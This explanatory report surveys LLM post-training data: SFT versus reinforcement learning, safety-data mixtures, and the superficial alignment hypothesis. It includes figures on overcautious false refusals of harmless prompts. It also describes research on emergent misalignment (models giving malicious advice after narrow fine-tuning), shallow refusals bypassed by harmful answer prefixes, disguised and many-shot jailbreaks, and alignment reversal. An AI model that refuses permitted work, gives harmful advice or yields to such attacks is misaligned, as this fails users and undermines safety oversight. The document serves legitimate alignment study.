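NVIDIA compared two ways to continue training Nano after about three passes over the demonstrations. One version continued SFT to about five passes, by which point it had fully converged. The other switched to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Even a fairly short run of reinforcement learning matched or beat the longer SFT in every area tested.

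This is evidence against further passes over the same demonstrations. The experiment did not include new demonstrations, while reinforcement learning introduced many new tasks. The team had roughly 350,000 tasks, including 121,000 in mathematics and 135,000 science questions, and removed those the model already solved every time. Each task needed a way to check the model's answer but no written demonstration.

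NVIDIA reports that very long SFT stages can also reduce how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. The same concern led Meta to cut its demonstrations for Llama 4.

A side experiment with Nano shows that a few thousand preference pairs can correct a narrow fault. NVIDIA built about 50,000 pairs from 2,000 mathematics and science problems, partly to stop the model from calling tools it didn't have. DPO cut such calls on the GPQA science questions from 8.33% of attempts to 0.7% and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 69.2%. Using 10,000 pairs worked about as well, but this doesn't test the value of 50,000, because training lasted only 50 steps with 128 pairs each. That is 6,400 pairs in total, so most of the larger set would have gone unused.

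Ultra and 3.5 Super also learned from specialist models without stored demonstrations. The student writes its own answer, and the specialist for that subject gives a probability for each token $y_t$ in its context $c_t$. Training then adjusts the student according to

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the specialist and $\pi_S$ the student. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the value is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. For 3.5 Super, this stage took 70 updates and about 56,000 prompts. That is a small number beside the millions of demonstrations, but every token carries a signal from a specialist that had its own extensive training.

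### The human preferences behind Nano's reward model

For Nano, NVIDIA trained Qwen3 235B to act as a reward model that reasons before it scores. The human data came from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, and from part of a set of 140,000 Arena comparisons. The team added synthetic safety pairs, some of which favored a helpful answer to a harmless prompt over a refusal.

The reward model learned by reinforcement learning to predict people's judgments. It gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and then a ranking $k$ from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is). With stars for the labels in the data, its own reward is

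$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |h_1-h_1^*| - |h_2-h_2^*| - |k-k^*|$$

where $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2. A prediction of 5, 2 and 1 earns −2, while a perfect prediction earns zero.

These labels can guide a lot of training because the reward model trained on them can keep judging new answers. In each RLHF step, Nano generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments per prompt, so the team arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which still required 2,048 comparisons per step. After about 70 steps, the reward model would have made more comparisons than the full Arena set contains. Any consistent bias in the human labels would carry over into these comparisons.

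Later models still used human data. NVIDIA added recently collected human preferences for Super and used newly collected preference data again for 3.5 Super. It did not report the number for either model.

### Supervision inherited from teacher models

The figure of 20,000 human annotations covers only those NVIDIA collected for Nemotron-4. Mixtral, which generated the first round of data, was already an assistant, so its developer's post-training influenced every answer. NVIDIA also used real users' prompts, the answer keys of GSM8K and MATH, and human-annotated public question-answering datasets.

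The later models depend on many more teachers. For Nano, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B generated solutions in mathematics, DeepSeek R1 generated code, and models from Alibaba and Moonshot AI carried out command-line tasks. Each developer had already post-trained its model, often on data it has not described in detail. A full count of the human judgments behind Nano would include those used to train its teachers, but nobody has published enough information to make one.

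NVIDIA also included 4.3 million difficult science questions in Nano's pretraining data, with reasoning and answers generated by Qwen3 235B. These examples contain 31.7 billion tokens and are not part of the 18 million demonstrations.

Changing the teacher model can change how much a student gains from training on the same problems. NVIDIA reports that Ultra's reasoning mostly stopped improving after one pass over solutions by DeepSeek V4 Pro. For 3.5 Super, the team had Kimi K3 write new solutions to the mathematics and science problems, and performance kept rising over several passes. The developers suspect that Kimi's reasoning is more concise and that a smaller model takes longer to learn from it. The two students also differ in size and earlier training, so the teacher may not explain the whole difference.

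Ultra also provides a more direct test of whether a student model can outperform its teacher. NVIDIA trained a reasoning specialist on science solutions by DeepSeek V4 Pro, then compared the two models on six benchmarks. The specialist led by 4.5 points on one set of olympiad mathematics problems, trailed by 2.4 on the broad exam HLE, and was within a point on the other four. Imitation gave the specialist much of its teacher's ability, but its lead in mathematics may have come from later reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them.

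Student models can also learn a teacher model's unwanted behavior. When NVIDIA audited Nano's synthetic data, it found that some teachers occasionally produced reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The team removed examples containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party", but this kind of filter would miss an answer that showed the same bias in neutral language.

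## How much data teaches a model to refuse

Safety training that makes an assistant comply with fewer harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones. The violation rate can level off after a few hundred examples while the false refusal rate keeps rising.

### A threshold for refusing

Suppose that an assistant gives each prompt a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold $t$. Scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful prompts follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The assistant then refuses a share $H$ of harmful prompts and a share $B$ of harmless ones:

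$$H = \Phi(d-t), \qquad B = \Phi(-t), \qquad d = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(B)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $d = 2$ and $t = 1$, the assistant refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering $t$ to 0.5 raises these rates to 93% and 31%. With $d = 3$ and $t = 1.5$, the rates are 93% and 7%. Safety data can make an assistant more cautious about everything, which lowers $t$, or better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which raises $d$. Only a higher $d$ can make the assistant both answer fewer harmful prompts and refuse fewer harmless ones.

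Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured both rates for five assistants that can answer in Arabic, using 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. When they trained the assistants only on refusals, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Mixing refusals with ordinary helpful answers prevented this. The researchers then applied DPO to the models trained on these mixtures. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones, and the last column gives $d$ calculated from those figures.

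| Model | Before | After mixed SFT | After DPO | $d$ at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | 1.95, 2.40, 2.16 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.0% / 90.0% | – | 1.22, 2.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | 2.08, 2.23, 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | 1.87, 2.21, 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | 1.91, 2.33, 2.35 |

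SFT raised $d$ in every model, but Llama and the two Qwen models also became more cautious and refused at least twice as many harmless prompts. DPO made Llama more cautious and Qwen2.5 7B less so, but barely changed how well either model distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. The calculation is rough because real scores may not follow a normal distribution and the automatic judge matched human labels only 89% of the time.

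The best mixture also varied by model. Refusals made up 5% of the selected mixture for four of the models, but with that share Fanar refused only 79% of harmful prompts. It needed a mixture with 20% refusals to reach a 90% refusal rate. Raising the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% also raised the rate on harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points, and no setting tested on Fanar reached 95%.

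### Up to 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team ran the largest published test of this kind. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned the base model on each mixture for two epochs and scored the models' answers with Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models.

As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose substantially and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed level. The team suggested that the model already had enough helpfulness data to keep that score from falling.

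False refusals rose, but there were too few on the ordinary helpfulness prompts to move the average. The rate on those prompts went from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight among more than 16,000 prompts. The team also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. On these, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57. The effect on users depends on how often they write such prompts.

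Sample answers suggest that the amount of safety data at which the model starts to refuse varies by prompt. Asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, the model supplied insults when trained on 10,000 safety examples. When trained on 25,000, it declined to be offensive and offered milder jokes. Asked to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited out for a slice, the model played along when trained on 50,000 safety examples but refused when trained on all 100,000, saying it was important to be respectful. These are single answers, so chance may partly explain the differences.

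### A few hundred examples

Much smaller amounts can remove most of the plainly harmful answers. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on mixtures of 20,000 Alpaca examples and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. They made the safety examples from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, which GPT-3.5 rewrote as instructions and answered safely.

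Without safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the authors checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture. LIMA, trained with only 13 safety examples, had been unreliable on malicious prompts. Adding the safety data barely changed scores on three standard benchmarks. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

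Training with 2,000 safety examples led to needlessly cautious answers or outright refusals on more than half of 50 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this type. They did not train on more than 2,000 safety examples or test deliberate attempts to get around the model's refusals.

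Both the number and the form of the training prompts mattered. A model trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on the same requests written as instructions. Including both forms would help more than adding more questions.

### Larger models and the rest of the mixture

The right amount of safety data depends on the size of the model. For Llama 3, Meta trained 8B and 70B models on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and plotted violations against false refusals. The 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data to be about as safe as the 70B models. The larger models also balanced the two errors better because they were better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones, which corresponds to a higher $d$ in the threshold model. Meta published the plot without the sizes of the mixtures, so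 it doesn't show how many fewer safety examples a larger model needs. Meta also reported that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity.

The other examples in the mixture can counteract the safety data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless datasets. Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Datasets for a single task, such as grade-school mathematics, mostly had little effect. Five hundred safety examples may therefore have more effect when mixed with mathematics problems than with general instructions. Runs that differed only in their random seed could be up to 26 points apart.

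This may help explain why large mixtures contain far more than a few hundred safety examples. Tülu 3's mixture had about 111,000, and leaving them out lowered the model's safety score by 18 points. But no one has published results for that mixture with intermediate amounts of safety data, so a much smaller set might have raised the score nearly as much.

### How the wording of refusals affects the curve

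A typical refusal in the training data begins with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on general instructions from Alpaca plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 of Bianchi's safety examples, in which the refusals kept the statement, the reason or both. The table shows the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that each model refused after training with 256 and with 2,048 safety examples.

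| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 54% → 82% | 45% → 57% | 46% → 61% | 58% → 81% |
| Statement and reason | 60% → 66% | 48% → 52% | 52% → 57% | 53% → 63% |
| Reason only | 35% → 34% | 24% → 34% | 32% → 41% | 29% → 44% |

With 256 statement-only examples, the models already complied with no more than 5% of plainly harmful requests, so further examples mostly added false refusals. Training on reasons alone gave the fewest false refusals at every size, but they still rose with more data in three of the four models.

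All of these rates are high, partly because the judge counted an answer with any disclaimer as a refusal. The mixtures were also unusually heavy in safety data. The main experiment used 1,024 general examples, so adding 2,048 safety examples would make safety data two thirds of the total, compared with a tenth at most in Meta's test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused only 17% of the same harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones.

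Reason-only training made models slightly less safe than statement-only training. On one set of malicious instructions, Mistral complied with 12% after reason-only training on 512 examples, compared with 2% after statement-only training. With 2,048 examples, the gap shrank to between zero and four points across the models.

Part of the harm seems to come from repeating any fixed opening. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusing, before every reason, Llama's false refusals rose from 35% to 55%. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different versions lowered false refusals from 60% to 45%. In another trial, they added refusal statements only to the training answers whose prompts contained the word "shoot", about 51 in all. Compliance with harmless prompts containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or more when they added the statements to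 answers for prompts with other keywords instead. The model had learned to associate the word "shoot" with refusing, and more such examples would strengthen that association.

Giving a reason before the refusal also helps. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples, with or without a written reflection on the request before each refusal. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B complied with 96% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 64% without reflections, and still complied with no more than 1% of harmful requests. Both versions used the same number of safety examples, so the improvement came entirely from their content.

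### Harmless look-alikes in the training data

Developers can also add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), this cut refusals of new harmless look-alikes from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the matching harmful prompts fell from 92% to 88%. The model became less cautious, but it also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. By the formula above, $d$ rose from 1.84 to 2.89, a much larger change than DPO produced in any of the Arabic models.

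*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces false refusals to wording that harmful training prompts share with harmless ones. Training on harmless data built around that wording reduced false refusals. With less similar data, the model refused more harmless prompts, but attacks on it also succeeded less often.

Meta relied heavily on borderline prompts in training Llama 3, with a higher ratio of them to harmful prompts in the more difficult risk areas. It used both kinds of prompt in SFT and DPO and adjusted the mixture for each model size. A count of safety examples without the borderline prompts would miss much of the data that taught Llama 3 when to refuse.

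### Tests with disguised requests, other languages and long conversations

A violation rate near zero can mean that the test is too easy. Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 refusals with statements and reasons. The model complied with 2% of the direct requests in the AdvBench benchmark, but with 21% on average across four harder benchmarks, which include requests disguised to get past a model's training. A curve drawn from AdvBench would look flat from 256 examples on, even if more data reduced compliance with the disguised requests. The test may also be too small, since a model that refuses all of 100 harmful prompts could still have a true violation rate of about 3%.

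Different measures can even give opposite trends. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter Llama model through five epochs of training on Alpaca. Its answers became less harmful according to one judge, but it complied with more of the harmful requests according to another. Both can be true because an answer can engage with a harmful request without containing anything dangerous. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 answers that did not properly refuse a harmful prompt, and only 25 were harmful. Others were confused, refused in part, or steered the user toward something safe.

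Their Arabic models also show that refusal can carry over poorly to another way of writing the same language. The harmful training prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the models refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts on a test mostly in that form. Many people also write Arabic informally in Latin letters, and the same models refused between 35% and 89% of harmful prompts written that way. The model that refused 89% also refused 57% of harmless prompts. Training had raised every model's refusal rate on harmful prompts in Latin letters, so some of the refusal behavior transferred. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests used different prompts and the judge was less accurate on Latin-letter text.

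Meta found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages. Some languages benefited from data in related languages, while others needed more data of their own. This helps explain why NVIDIA used translation to triple its safety set.

The Llama 2 team found that conversations with several turns were more likely than single prompts to produce unsafe answers, both from its own models and from others it tested. Llama 3 accepts much longer inputs, so an attacker can fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Meta added demonstrations in which the assistant stays safe after reading such examples, and this largely neutralized attacks that used up to 256 examples. Meta reported little or no effect on false refusals, but it had no harmless version of this test, so it could not measure whether the model had also become too cautious in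 long conversations of this kind.

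## What the data curves say about how deep alignment goes

The shape of a data curve alone can't show whether post-training selects something the base model already had or teaches it something new. A few hundred safety examples can make a model refuse nearly every plainly harmful request, which suggests that the base model could already recognize such requests and only had to learn to decline them. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis extend this reasoning to assistants in general, arguing that if a curve flattens early, post-training must be selecting something that pretraining supplied. Critics point to curves that keep rising and conclude that post-training teaches.

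### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines four claims: an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining; its abilities, such as solving a problem in several steps, do too; alignment mainly changes the style and format of its answers; and a small number of examples is enough to do this. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a house style with hundreds of rules might take 100,000 examples to learn, while a single example can teach a new fact.

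The best argument for selection is that the data contain so little information. LIMA's thousand demonstrations were too few to have taught the model the facts in its answers, so most of those facts must have come from pretraining. This argument depends on how high the model scores, not on whether the curve is flat, since a curve that flattens at a poor score shows only that more of the same data didn't help.

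In mathematics tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, models' reasoning kept improving long after their answer format had settled. This is the best argument that fine-tuning teaches models to reason better. The researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

### Other explanations for plateaus and rises

Both arguments have to rule out other causes. The table gives an experiment that could help to identify each one.

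| Curve | Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would favor this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training has finished selecting an existing ability | Sample many answers per question from the base model and check them against an answer key | The base model already finds nearly every answer that the trained model gives |
| Plateau | The measure has reached its limit | Score the same models on a harder test | The curve rises again |
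| Plateau | New examples repeat old ones | Keep the dataset the same size but swap in kinds of example it lacks | The score rises |
| Rise | The data cover more kinds of task | Add some kinds of task and hold back others | Scores rise only on the kinds added |
| Rise | Training draws out an existing ability more reliably | Search for a short prompt or tiny adapter that gives the base model the same score | The search finds one |
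| Rise | Training builds a new skill | Pretrain a model on text that lacks the skill, then fine-tune it | The model gains the skill, though no prompt could draw it from the base model |

Several of these causes have already appeared. LIMA's curve may be flat partly because the grading scale rewarded formatting, and its later improvement came from adding 30 dialogues, a kind of example its training data had lacked. Much of the data NVIDIA added to its agent set covered new subject areas, so any gains may come from broader coverage. Sampling from the base model also needs care, because with enough tries a model will get some short answers right by luck.

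The experiment on new skills is the hardest to run, because nobody can list everything in trillions of tokens of pretraining text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by training models from scratch in an artificial world. In one test, the researchers varied how often the pretraining data showed a "misaligned" way of doing each task, from 32.5% to 100% of the time. They then fine-tuned each model for only eight updates on the misaligned way of doing one task in one domain.

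The variant's share in pretraining barely affected how widely the behavior spread to other domains when the task was easy, but it seemed to matter when the task was harder. Even the lowest share was almost a third, so this test can't show whether fine-tuning could have built the behavior from nothing, though a test with a share of zero could.

### Counting bits instead of examples

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the number of examples with an amount of information. It defines the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program $P$ can also use a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity is

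$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Without a pretrained model, a program that solves 70% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With access to a pretrained model, the program may need only a few instructions. The hypothesis is that many complex tasks become simple given a pretrained model. The researchers measure the best score at each program length rather than setting a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial.

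Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many and kept the best. Some programs stored a prompt, some stored training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others stored the parameters of a small adapter. Prompts usually did best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

Storing a token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014. The model encodes each batch of training examples after learning from the earlier batches, so material it has already learned takes few bits. Counting examples would instead give a near-duplicate the same weight as an example of something new. Prompts, examples and adapters can also all be measured in bits, so their sizes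 can be compared on one scale.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long raised it to 78.4%, and the longest programs hardly improved on that. The curve rises steeply over the first few hundred bytes and very slowly afterward, so supporters and critics of the hypothesis may be describing different parts of it.

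The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. The table gives the models' best scores and the program lengths at which the scores leveled off. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Model and test | Best score before | Length needed | Best score after | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 GB | 82.8% | about 1.25 kB |
| SmolLM3 3B, IFEval | 49.6% | – | 70.5% | about 1.25 kB |
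| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 MB | – | about 1.25 kB |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 MB | – | about 1.25 kB |

With random parameters instead of pretrained ones, Olmo 3 7B reached only 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval. Pretraining therefore made high scores possible, and post-training made them reachable with programs at least 500 times shorter. SmolLM3's best scores also rose by more than 20 points, more than expected if post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach.

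These lengths are all upper limits, and the 6.2 GB is probably far too high. That is about the size of SmolLM3's parameters at 16 bits each, so the best program seems to have stored a full fine-tuned copy of the model. According to the paper, the mathematics training set compresses to about 4 MB. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should produce much the same model.

A bigger problem is that both models' post-training included data based on GSM8K and IFEval. The programs may have been short because post-training had already covered the tests. To help separate this effect, the researchers also tested translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The "before" models also seem to come from the end of the first pretraining stage. If so, the comparison includes mid-training, which for SmolLM3 was another 3.2 trillion tokens.

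The program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. For an adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, it counts only the adapter's size. SmolLM3 had already been post-trained on 37.5 billion tokens, so the kilobyte measures what one more task requires after that training, not how much it takes to turn a base model into an assistant.

Another way to define "superficial" is by which part of the model changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adapts only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. This reproduced the effects of alignment on safety and toxicity but left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The task-complexity researchers object that changing only this layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what one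 layer can read out. A change can therefore be small in bits without being confined to one part of the model.

### Few examples, broad changes

A few thousand examples on one topic can change how a model answers unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The amount of data and nearly all of the text were the same, so neither can explain the difference.

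*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The team then varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health but not until 75% for code.

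The OpenAI team explains this broad change as a form of selection, so the examples may not have taught the model anything deep. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including criminals and sarcastic advisers, and a model that learns to imitate them can produce bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these characters, including their other habits.

To test this, the team split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2 million features and looked for ones that had become more active. One responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If the explanation is right, the ability came from pretraining, as the hypothesis claims. But the change went well beyond style and format, since advice to rob a bank differs from good advice in substance.

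Nadaf found further evidence in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he located a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Alibaba had already post-trained this model, so the directions may not come from pretraining.

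In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also studied base models and found that the activity test questions produced in them before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects among characters the model can already play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters, which would be a deeper change than switching between them.

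The number of examples poorly predicts how large these changes will be. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by five points or raised it by ten, depending on which ones the researchers removed. The form of the text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents written by people had no reliable effect, while fine-tuning them on synthetic instructions and answers based on the same content caused broad misalignment.

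### Many examples, changes in the first few tokens

A large dataset can also produce a shallow change, one that mostly affects the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on harmful answers, one token at a time. The chat and base models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens and were much closer after that.

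Those tokens have a large effect even without alignment training. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the base model could already continue a refusal once it was started.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

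$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\prod_{t>1}\pi(h_t \mid x, h_{<t})$$

Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer, once begun, has a probability of 0.9. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, but the rest is as likely as before once the answer has begun. On ordinary prompts, the violation rate would be close to zero whether training had changed one token or a hundred, so a data curve of violation rates can't measure how many tokens deep the change goes.

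Qi and colleagues explain why more of the usual data wouldn't fix the problem. People who write demonstrations have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalize.

The researchers wrote 256 examples of the missing kind, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these and on its own answers to ordinary prompts. Meta had trained the model with 1.4 million comparisons, but it still completed 51.5% of answers harmfully when the first ten tokens were already harmful. After the fine-tuning, that rate dropped to 2.9%, while the model's win rate on ordinary prompts fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

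The training method can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version raised a measure of unsafe-token suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

A shallow change in a model's output doesn't mean the model no longer detects harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal activity there. This activity separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers went on, although the model wasn't using this information to stop.

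### Data volume and reversal

Depth can also mean durability, or how well alignment survives later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, link this directly to data volume. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, since better prediction means shorter codes. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. With $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measuring how poorly the model compresses the first two, they prove under certain assumptions that

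$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. As new data come in, the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. For LIMA, $k$ would be about 2 million. The proof is only a rough guide to practice because it concerns a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

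Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The first result appears to conflict with the theorem, in which more alignment data lowers $k$ and should make alignment hold better. The researchers attribute this result to a stronger pull back toward the pretrained state, because more training had moved the models further from it.

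Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that later training quickly reversed the first stage, however long that stage had been. Models trained to be misaligned lost that behavior just as readily when trained on harmless data, so fragility isn't peculiar to safety training. They also built four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster from the same starting point, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety.

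Some training examples also undo more alignment than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a disproportionate share of the reversion comes from examples that the aligned model predicts badly.

Fast reversal is weak evidence that a change was shallow. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment in 35 updates of four examples each, using either secure code or correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some effect of its original training remained.

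Even the speed of reversal can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a misaligned Qwen model recover within about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

Huang and colleagues also found that training had a lasting effect that was not visible in the scores. They trained models toward a behavior, reversed it until the score was close to its original level, and then repeated the first training. Models that had trained longer the first time relearned the behavior faster, even though all the models began the retraining with about the same score. The pattern held for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews.
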